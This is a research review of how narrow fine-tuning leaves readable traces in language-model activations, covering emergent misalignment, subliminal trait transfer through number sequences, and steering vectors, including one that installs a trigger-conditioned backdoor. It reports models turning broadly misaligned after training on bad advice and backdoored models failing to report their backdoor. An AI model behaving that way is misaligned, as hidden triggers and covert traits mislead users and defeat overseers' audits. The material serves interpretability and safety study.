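Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the original model, the fine-tuned model and some ordinary web text, but none of the training data. The researchers run both models on 10,000 web texts and record the hidden states at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position j, they average the activation difference over all the texts:

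δⱼ = average of (h'ⱼ − hⱼ),

where h' is the fine-tuned model's hidden state and h the original's. This gives five vectors, one for each position.

They then translate each vector into words, mainly with Patchscope. The model receives a prompt that repeats words, as in "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the hidden state at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector and read the tokens the model predicts next. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to name whatever the vector represents.

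Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to the hidden state at every token while it answers ordinary requests. They use the greatest strength that still produces coherent text. One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Patchscope's top tokens for the same model included "stocks" and "investments".

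Averaging over unrelated texts cancels much of what varies between them and keeps what they share. The average can therefore reveal an input-independent component in the hidden states, but it doesn't by itself show how large that component is compared with the part that varies.

The difference at the first position can also be constant for a trivial reason. Gemma 3 1B receives the same marker at the start of every text and has processed nothing else at that point, so any change in its hidden state there must be the same for every text. But Minder and colleagues looked as far as the 128th token and still found information about the training subject, though usually less of it.

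### How much the traces reveal

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true, for instance that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, and six on a guessing game with a secret word. The remaining model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

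To measure how informative the traces are, the researchers asked an AI investigator, based on GPT-5, to work out what each model had been trained to do. Some investigators received the translated tokens and steered answers. The others received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Most could also question the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of times. A second AI model graded each conclusion from 1 to 5. The table counts a grade of at least 2 as finding the broad aim and a grade of at least 4 as a detailed description:

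| Investigator | Questions allowed | Broad aim | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An answer could count as identifying the broad aim without giving much detail. For a model trained on bad medical advice, it was enough to say that the training concerned medicine. The 91 percent figure therefore shows that the subject of the training is easy to read from the traces, but it is much weaker evidence that the traces reveal what the model learned about that subject.

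### Removing the trace

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the models use the change they had found. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text, and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original's:

h* = Ph + (I − P)h', with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

The matrix P keeps the part of a hidden state that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ points along the first of two coordinates, and fine-tuning moved a hidden state from (1, 4) to (3, 5), the replacement gives (1, 5).

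This replacement made three small models trained on false claims worse at predicting their training documents. It made Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B better at predicting unrelated web text. It made Gemma 3 1B slightly worse at predicting web text, but by about as much as replacing other directions did. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far Gemma's hidden states had moved overall, which makes any such replacement disruptive.

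The comparison directions were differences between the original model's hidden states at pairs of random positions in chat text. Purely random vectors would have been too easy a comparison, because later layers may ignore them. Replacement along the comparison directions had little effect in the other two models.

The test shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't isolate a constant shift, because the replacement undoes everything that fine-tuning did along δ, including any part that depended on the input. Suppose fine-tuning had moved another text from (1, 4) to (7, 5). The replacement would also bring its first coordinate back to 1, although that text had moved three times as far.

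### A theme shared by every example

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme on every input, and nothing in the training data penalizes it for doing so on unrelated text.

A simplified calculation makes the argument concrete. Suppose fine-tuning on baking documents can change the log-odds of baking words in either of two ways:

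- by k on every text
- by k·t(x), where t(x) is 1 for text about baking and 0 for other text

On the training documents, t(x) is always 1, so both changes produce the same predictions and the same loss. Learning when the theme applies would therefore not lower the training loss. With k = 3, the probability that the next word is a baking word might rise from 0.1 to 2 percent. On web text that contains no such words, this raises the average loss from about 0.001 to 0.020 per token, but the training loss does not include this increase if the model trains only on baking documents.

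On this account, a constant shift is better evidence of how uniform the training data was than of how deep the model's learning was. The model may also have learned detailed claims about oven temperatures and frozen butter, but nothing in its training would have taught it to confine the theme to baking.

### Mixing in unrelated text

If this explanation is right, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken the trace, because the model then does better by applying the theme selectively. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents.

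Adding one part web text to ten parts synthetic documents, the smallest amount tested, greatly reduced the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the comparison measurements. With equal parts, no investigator reached an average grade above 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic documents, steering had almost no effect in any of the three models, though Patchscope still produced some relevant tokens for Qwen3 1.7B.

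Dilution alone would not explain such a sharp fall. In the baking example, if the model could only add the same constant k on every text, mixing one part unrelated text with ten parts baking text would lower the best k from 3.0 to about 2.9. A large reduction fits better with a model that has begun to apply the theme selectively. However, how easily a trace can be read need not be proportional to its size. The models with added text also trained for longer, so the data mix was not the only difference.

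Mixing made the models learn the intended false claims somewhat less well. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model compared a true account with a false one. The drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace weakened much more than learning of the false claims did, so most of what these two models had learned did not depend on a strong trace.

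Other ways of weakening the trace worked less well. Training on fewer documents reduced it, but the model also learned the claims less well. Removing the five trace vectors from the middle layer throughout training still left a substantial trace. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so LoRA's restriction to a small update doesn't cause the effect.

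A general tendency from fine-tuning can remain in a model's next-token scores on unrelated text after it has become hard to read from averaged hidden states. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token. At each position in ordinary web text, it listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then identified the tokens that appeared most often in these lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data.

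A change can also be concentrated at particular tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model that describes activations in words, and recovered the secret word for most of the guessing-game models it tested. It reports that the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version can appear at tokens that refer to the model, such as the label "assistant". An average over the opening tokens of web text could miss such a change.

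### Broad training leaves little to read

Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis on three pairs of models from before and after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and kinds of request. They found no clear trace except for seven Chinese tokens in Qwen3 1.7B, which had meanings such as "on this basis" and may be unrelated to chat. Adapting models to medical, food or satellite images left a faint trace. The training data for these models were more varied than the synthetic documents but narrower than chat data.

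The traces of narrow training were still detectable when mixed with the effects of chat training. The researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the model from before its chat training, so the difference included both effects, and the investigator still identified the narrow subject about as well. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models, which safety researchers often build to study a known flaw, may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary training. For the same reason, a uniform shift in a narrowly trained model is weak evidence that ordinary safety training works the same way.

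But chat training may still shift every input in a similar direction, as preference training did in Raina and colleagues' study. The method detects words related to a subject, and a general push toward politeness or caution might not produce any recognizable set of words. Failing to find a readable trace therefore doesn't show that the change depended on the input's content.

### From bad advice to general misalignment

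The models trained on bad advice also changed on subjects unrelated to that advice. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When the same code appeared as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

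*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on each produced a similar degree of broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong ones.

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data with a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, or a general one, giving bad advice about everything. As with the baking theme, the two solutions can make the same predictions on the training data, because every example is about medicine. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models learn the general one.

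They showed that the narrow solution exists by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. With this penalty, a model could learn to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. They then compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency, meaning how low the training loss falls for a given size of change, and stability, meaning how little the loss rises when the solution is slightly disturbed. The general solution did better on both. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes the argument, models learn the general solution because it is easier for the optimizer. The same group had earlier found that training on different kinds of bad advice produced nearly the same direction in the residual stream.

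This differs from the theme explanation in that uniform data explain why training doesn't require the narrow solution, while efficiency and stability explain why it favors the general one. Under either explanation, a chat model can clearly still tell medicine from other subjects, and training with the penalty makes it use that distinction.

### Looking for a narrow solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a better-aligned solution by changing only the learning schedule, which sets the size of training steps over time. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules, then looked for runs that had both lower training loss and better alignment scores than another run. On their larger question sets, the biggest alignment gap between such runs was about 1.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. No schedule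 produced a clearly narrower solution. This fits Soligo and colleagues' account, but it covers only one model and one dataset.

The same study shows that a general solution need not shift every input equally. Zhang and colleagues measured the activation differences on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. They then tried to reconstruct each test prompt's difference from the average training difference plus the main directions in which the training differences varied. With 128 directions, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real differences at the prompt's last token. The match improved steadily as they added directions, whereas the average alone would have been enough if fine-tuning had added one constant vector.

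The reconstruction was also more accurate for test prompts whose representations in the original model were more similar to those of the training prompts. This similarity accounted for 84 percent of the variation in accuracy in the middle layer, but only 26 percent in the last layer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the representations of test prompts in broadly shared directions, with differences that depended partly on how closely the prompts resembled the training data.

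The general solution may be easy to learn partly because the model already has most of what it needs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The activation differences between the two prompts lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

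Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4 percent. Broad misalignment in this model thus seems to depend on a persona it could already represent before fine-tuning.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behavior on the training subject. Soligo and colleagues' work suggests that behaving badly only on that subject may be too hard to learn. Alternatively, the model may need the same directions to give reckless advice on any subject.

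### Misalignment without a clear trace

Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training. This weakened the traces, but misalignment persisted, and its rate depended far more on the kind of advice than on whether the data were mixed. The theme readable in the traces can therefore become weaker without a comparable drop in general misalignment, even though the same training produced both.

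*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on equal parts bad advice and chat data. Only one, a Qwen3-8B model given risky financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent. The paper attributes the low rates in the other five to the chat data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because their responses differed in length from the harmful ones. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

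A low rate on general questions may also hide a conditional change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in harmless data can leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble the training context, even when it shows no misalignment on other prompts. Such a model's behavior depends on its input, specifically on how closely the input resembles its training examples.

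## A system prompt's preference passed on through fine-tuning

The preference for cats in one of Minder and colleagues' models comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025. They gave a model a system prompt to love cats, had it continue random number sequences, and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, without the prompt, on the remaining sequences. Afterwards, the second copy named cats as its favorite animal far more often than before.

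In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt acts on the first model (the teacher) much as a constant steering vector would, and that fine-tuning installs a similar vector in the second model (the student). Their experiments test how much of a prompt's effect can be reproduced by applying the same shift to every input.

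The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each student trained on 10,000 sequences using a rank-8 LoRA. Another AI model removed sequences with possible hints about cats, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. Over six training runs, the students named cats in 67.7 percent of answers on average, compared with 2.0 percent for the original model.

### The teacher vector and the student vector

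The teacher vector is the average shift that the prompt causes in the original model's hidden state, and the student vector is the average shift that fine-tuning causes:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

v_student = average of [h'(neutral prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

Here h is the original model's hidden state, h' is the student's, and x is a request to continue a number sequence. Neither average includes any questions about animals.

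During training, the student's average shift grew steadily closer in direction to the teacher vector. The cosine similarity stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a neutrally prompted teacher. Training on numbers might shift all students in similar ways, so the researchers also subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common. Each student vector still matched its own teacher's, and its similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

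Four further tests changed the vectors directly:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the original model | The model shows much of the preference without training |
| Undo the student's shift along its vector | Over half of the learned behavior disappears |
| Steer the teacher with its vector instead of prompting it | Students trained on its numbers acquire the preference |
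| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes | Almost no preference passes on |

The tests that add a vector are better evidence for a constant shift than those that remove a direction, because removing a direction also removes variation between inputs. Minder and colleagues' replacement test has the same drawback.

The researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. When they steered the Qwen teacher, they added its vector at three times the measured size. This may have compensated for adding it at only one layer, since a prompt affects every layer. Because of the larger size, the test shows that the direction can carry the preference, but not that the prompt's average shift at one layer is large enough to do so.

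### Prompts that one vector captures poorly

Blank and colleagues also measured how well the vector predicts the teacher's numbers. The original model's loss on them was 0.727 per token. With the cat prompt in context it fell to 0.586, and with the teacher vector added at the start of the answer it fell to 0.682. The vector accounted for about a third of the prompt's effect on number predictions. Adding it at other strengths or positions might have accounted for more, but a vector that reproduces a preference can leave much of a prompt's effect unexplained.

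Prompts also differ in how much of their effect a vector captures. For each of 16 animals, the researchers measured how often the original model named the animal when they added the teacher vector, and how often a student trained on that teacher's numbers named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers produced the preference. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data. The student had acquired it after ten passes.

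The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. To check that steering did more than make these models repeat an animal's name, the researchers used only steering strengths at which the model named the animal in under 10 percent of answers to negative questions, such as which animal it liked least.

Blank and colleagues conclude that prompts poorly approximated by a steering vector do not pass on their trait. System prompts thus differ in how closely their effect resembles a constant shift, even when their wording is nearly the same. Researchers can measure this by adding a prompt's average shift to the model's activations and comparing the result with the prompt's own effect.

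But a failure to steer doesn't show that a prompt's effect depends on content. The giraffe prompt might shift hidden states in different directions for different inputs, so that the average contains little of its effect. It might also shift them all equally but too weakly to change an answer. Blank and colleagues favor the second kind of explanation, in which the model represents some traits only weakly. To decide between the two, researchers would have to compare the shift on each input with the average.

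### What number data can carry

Suppose a prompt shifts the hidden state for an input x by

v + u(x),

where v is the same for every input and u(x) is zero unless the input concerns the prompt's subject. On requests for numbers, only v is present, so the teacher's sequences can carry only v. A safety prompt might add a little caution everywhere and a strong push toward refusal on harmful requests. A student trained on the prompted model's numbers would then acquire the caution without the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

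This decomposition is an interpretation that Blank and colleagues did not test. It would explain why their experiment favors prompts that act like a constant vector, since the rest of a prompt's effect would not show up in number data.

In their own explanation, numbers can carry a preference for cats because adding a "cat" vector to a model not only makes it more likely to talk about cats but also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student with the same original weights can predict those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

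The same changes in the numbers would not correspond to a "cat" vector in a different model. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher prompted to prefer cats named cats in 1.2 percent of answers, slightly below Qwen's original rate.

Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation. Dong and colleagues' criterion distillation worked in a similar way. Blank and colleagues' student models even learned vectors similar to random ones added to the teacher, though these produced no recognizable trait. Fine-tuning can therefore install a nearly constant shift even if it has no meaning.

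A student can also acquire something less specific than its teacher's prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B students on numbers from teachers told either to love or to hate cats. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8 percent for the original model. The students had picked up the topic of cats but little of their teacher's attitude toward them.

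The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson. Students named it as their favorite in 65 percent of answers when the teacher loved it and 3 percent when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than they pick up the teacher's own trait.

### Evidence that the student's shift varies

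The student vector is an average over number requests with a neutral system prompt, so it can't show whether fine-tuning causes the same shift in other contexts. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the preference depends heavily on the system prompt. One set of Qwen students trained with the model's default system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. They named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with that prompt but 12.9 percent with an empty prompt, close to the original model's 8.9 percent.

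When the researchers switched on the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, the preference largely disappeared. The students' shift therefore depends on the input, but on a familiar word in the system prompt rather than on what the user asks.

Amjith and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed a student's hidden states more at text tokens than at image tokens. When they added the average shift at text tokens to the original model's hidden states at every token, its representations of unrelated images moved toward the teacher's trait about twice as far as the student's had.

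*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) disputes the idea that students of prompted teachers learn a steering vector. It compares prompted and steered teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers shifted in the direction of the teacher's vector, most clearly at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although they had acquired comparable preferences.

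Their comparison vector came from requests such as "Tell me about cats", not from the shift that the system prompt caused, so the students could have learned the prompt's shift without matching that vector. Another of their results is harder to dismiss. When they froze the model and trained a single vector on the numbers, the vector transferred the preference from steered teachers but not reliably from prompted ones.

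Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) had a similar result in *Subliminal Steering* with a vector that could act on many layers. They could recover the original vector from a steered teacher's numbers, but preliminary attempts with prompted teachers failed. A single direction may still be important for passing on a prompted preference, since removing it from the teacher prevented nearly all transfer in Blank and colleagues' experiments. But the student probably learns more than one constant vector, and Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect.

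### Low rank, optimizers and the amount of data

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the preference passed on only with low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer. An optimizer turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same step size for every weight, while an adaptive optimizer such as Adam scales the step separately for each one. The researchers found that the gradients from the teacher's numbers contain a small, consistent push along the teacher vector. Under SGD, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the update, so this push has little effect.

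Later work shows that neither condition is necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on different amounts of data from a teacher with a preference for cats, choosing the best step size for each setting. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-one LoRA student named cats in 87 percent of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3 percent. With 500,000 distinct sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on a strong preference. Training with SGD passed on the preference with 100,000 distinct sequences, but not with 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. Morgulis and Hewitt found that when the teachers were steered, both full fine-tuning and SGD passed on preferences even with 10,000 sequences.

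Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank and more varied data both favor simple solutions, and that learning a general preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them. If so, how closely fine-tuning resembles a constant shift may depend on the training method as well as the teacher's prompt. However, the fully fine-tuned students that acquired the preference from large datasets did not seem to have low-rank weight changes, so a simple solution need not be low-rank.

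### Rules that depend on content

Blank and colleagues studied preferences and styles, such as loving cats or talking like a pirate, mostly in models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They did not test safety rules, which should produce different responses to harmful and harmless requests. A constant shift might be enough to reproduce a preference but not such a rule.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that must depend on the prompt's content. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French to an average of 95.5 percent of prompts with female names. Students were then trained on the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French.

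The students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with the female names used to train the teachers, and on 20.2 percent of prompts with new female names. They never did so on prompts with male names or no names. Training on unrelated data can thus pass on part of a conditional rule.

This limits the interpretation that numbers carry only the constant part of an intervention. The teacher's weight changes seem to affect the numbers it generates even when the rule doesn't apply, and a student that started from the same weights can learn some of the rule from them. But these teachers learned the rule through fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a student would also learn it from a teacher that was given the rule in a system prompt.

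The transfer also needed favorable conditions. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone, and their individual rates ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 percent. The rate never exceeded 1 percent when both teacher and student used a rank-8 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward weights instead of only the attention weights.

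The same paper tested whether one vector could match what students learn about a skill. A teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training a student on those answers raised its counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Adding a vector trained directly on the counting task at one layer gave 48.8 percent. For counts higher than any in the teacher's training, accuracy was 11.1 percent for the student and zero with the vector. The student had learned something that this vector did not capture, though vectors at several layers might have done better.

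For the French rule, however, adding a constant vector to the original model was enough to create a teacher. The researchers added the vector at the last token of each prompt and collected 4.5 million number sequences. A student trained only on these numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, answered in French on up to 17.0 percent of prompts with female names, though this fell to 8.5 percent by the end of training. It never answered the other prompts in French. Because the vector was the same for every prompt, the model's own processing of the prompt must have distinguished between the names.

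## One constant vector that produces conditional behavior

Dubiński and colleagues used a constant vector to create a teacher whose students answered in French only when a prompt contained a female name. Wang, Engels and colleagues had earlier found a constant vector with a similarly conditional effect and looked for the mechanism in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a fine-tuned model applies knowledge that no training example states.

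### Four tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks from earlier research:

- **Risky or safe behavior:** The model learns to choose the risky option every time, or the safe option every time, from questions that never label the options. The test is whether it then describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.
- **Risk backdoor:** A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the model learns to choose the risky option when the trigger is present and the safe option otherwise. The test is whether it reports having a backdoor.
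- **Locations:** The model learns the distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and well-known cities. The test is whether it can name the hidden city and answer questions about it.
- **Functions:** The model sees inputs and outputs of a numerical function that has a meaningless six-letter name. The test is whether it can describe the function in words or code.

*Interim Research Report* (Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2025), an earlier account of the two risk experiments, gives an example of a training question. The model must choose between posting a meme that is certain to get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 likes or none.

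The researchers applied LoRA only to the feed-forward weights, either in every layer or in a single layer. Outside the backdoor task, training only the best layer worked at least as well as training every layer. On the location and function tasks, LoRA on all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because the model overfitted to the training questions.

### How constant the shift was

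To find out what a single-layer update had learned, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks other than the backdoor, nearly all the absolute cosine similarities between pairs of these vectors were close to 1. The update therefore added vectors along almost the same line for both texts.

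As with Raina and colleagues' measurements, high cosine similarity doesn't show that the shift had a constant size. These similarities are absolute values, so they don't show its sign either. The update could have pushed one token strongly toward caution and another weakly toward risk.

*Interim Research Report* has better evidence about the sign. On a passage about poetry of roughly 90 tokens, the ordinary cosine similarities were close to 1 for every token except the first. The shift therefore kept the same sign across those tokens, although its size could have varied.

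A more direct test is to replace the update with a constant vector. The researchers first extracted one by averaging the update's direction and size over 20 tokens. On the function task, this vector matched LoRA in the early layers, but its results varied more and it generalized less well, so the averaging had lost some of the update's effect.

They also trained vectors from scratch, with all the model's weights frozen. On the three tasks other than the backdoor, these vectors did as well as LoRA or better. They were often quite different from the extracted vectors, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 in the experiments on safe behavior. On the function task, even vectors trained with different random seeds had low similarity to one another. Several different constant shifts can apparently lead the model to the same concept.

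For the location and function tasks, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the codename, so it had no effect on prompts that didn't mention "City 12345". The intervention depended on the input even though the vector was constant, because the researchers had decided in advance which tokens should receive it. Only the two risk tasks added a vector at the same position in every prompt, the last token before the answer.

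Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the relevant concept and uses that representation in many kinds of task, so fine-tuning only has to activate it. In the safe model, the extracted vector pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering", in several languages. A general push toward caution would explain why training on choices between memes also changed how the model described itself.

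### A backdoor from one vector

For the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained one vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model chose the risky option when the trigger was there and the safe option when it wasn't. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind was close to 100 percent.

No constant shift in log-odds could have this effect unless the original model already responded strongly to the trigger. Suppose it chose the risky option half the time with or without the trigger. To reach 98 percent with the trigger and 2 percent without it, the log-odds of the risky option must rise by 3.9 when the trigger is present and fall by 3.9 when it is absent. The same vector, added at the same place, therefore moves the model's answers in opposite directions. If we treat the trigger as the signal, d' goes from 0 to 4.1.

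The proposed explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to. Adding a constant vector to the hidden state changes that token's query vector from q to roughly q + u, where u is about the same for every prompt. Before the model rescales the attention weights to sum to 1, this multiplies the weight on a token j with key vector kⱼ by

exp(u·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the query. Tokens whose keys align with u gain attention at the expense of the others. *DISCO* (2025) proves a general version of this result for vectors added directly to queries.

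If the trigger's key aligns with u, the last token will attend to the trigger much more than before. If the trigger's value vector also points toward risk, the extra attention will bring that content into the last token's hidden state. A prompt without the trigger has no such key.

For example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens that receive equal attention, and one of them may be the trigger. The trigger adds 5 to the log-odds of the risky option, multiplied by its share of the attention. The steering vector lowers those log-odds by 2 directly and multiplies the trigger's attention weight by e⁴, which raises its share from 10 to 86 percent. If the log-odds would otherwise be 0, the probability of the risky choice is:

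| Prompt | Original model | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 50% | 12% |
| With the trigger | 62% | 91% |

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the original model. The backdoor stopped working, so the change in the queries is necessary for the behavior. The experiment doesn't show which tokens gain attention or whether the trigger's value vector points toward risk, and the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

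Refusal steering seems to work differently. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that freezing the attention scores reduced the effect of refusal steering by only about 9 percent. The steering vector acted mainly through the value vectors, where its direct contribution has the same direction for every input. It is therefore closer to an input-independent shift than the backdoor vector is. Freezing attention can help reveal whether any constant vector depends on redirecting the model to particular parts of the prompt.

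### What the backdoor model could not do

The backdoored models failed the test of out-of-context reasoning, doing worse than the original model when asked whether they had a backdoor. Models trained with LoRA also failed, so this result isn't evidence of a limit specific to constant vectors.

A reader of *Interim Research Report* suggested that training had taught the model to deny having a backdoor, because it had learned to be safe without the trigger and admitting to a hidden behavior sounds unsafe. The researchers replied that they had also trained models to behave normally without the trigger, as in the original version of the task. These models still did not report a backdoor more often than the original model did.

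In this second version, accuracy on new questions was also much worse. The report doesn't explain why. "Safe" may be a simpler target to learn than whatever the original model would have chosen, or a change that produces risky choices when the trigger is present may tend to affect other choices too. Either way, the near-perfect result comes from a task in which the model had to change its behavior on both kinds of prompt. It also comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions, so it shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behavior, but not how often this happens.

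### Reasoning gains from constant vectors

The same question arises for mathematical reasoning, where a useful answer must depend on the problem. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze two language models and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. Each vector was the same for every problem and every token. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

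| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| One vector in the best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector in the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |

With a vector in every layer, the models achieved 97 and 96 percent of the gain from training all the weights. These percentages somewhat overstate the vectors' performance, because the models sampled their answers at random from the predicted probabilities. When the original Qwen model always chose the most probable token instead, its accuracy rose from 14.3 to 24.8 percent without any training. Under that rule, accuracy was 42.6 percent with the vectors and 46.0 percent with full training, so the vectors recovered 84 percent of the gain.

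The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret because it directly changes the scores of possible next tokens, with no later layer to process it. In Qwen, it mainly favored the word "To". The model added the vector at every position, but the effect was concentrated on the first word of the answer. This is consistent with a nearly constant change to the scores at every position, which matters most where the favored token was already plausible.

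Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt. The unmodified model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The word contains no mathematics, so the original model must already have been able to solve these additional problems when its answer began with a suitable word. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the last-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap and mainly raised the probability of "Step".

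Vectors added in earlier layers have more opportunity to interact with the input. The shift is identical for every token where the vector is added, but it can come to differ between tokens in later layers. In the Qwen model, the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift was still at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added. For vectors added in the earliest layers, it eventually fell to around 0.3 before rising again near the end of the model.

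Attention was not always responsible for the gain. A vector from Qwen's second-to-last layer kept over half of its benefit when it was added after the final round of attention, just before the feed-forward step. It raised the probability of words and symbols that tend to continue a calculation, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution".

The vectors partly transferred between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. Transfer in the opposite direction gave only 28 percent, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Some of what the vectors activate seems to survive further training, but other models don't always respond to them in the same way.

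Meral and colleagues found a similar result in image generation, where constant vectors recovered between 90.0 and 96.3 percent of the gains from reinforcement learning in six models. This held even for requests that the original generator rarely got right. On one set of difficult prompts about which objects an image should contain, adding the vectors raised the success rate from 14.9 percent to about 78 percent.

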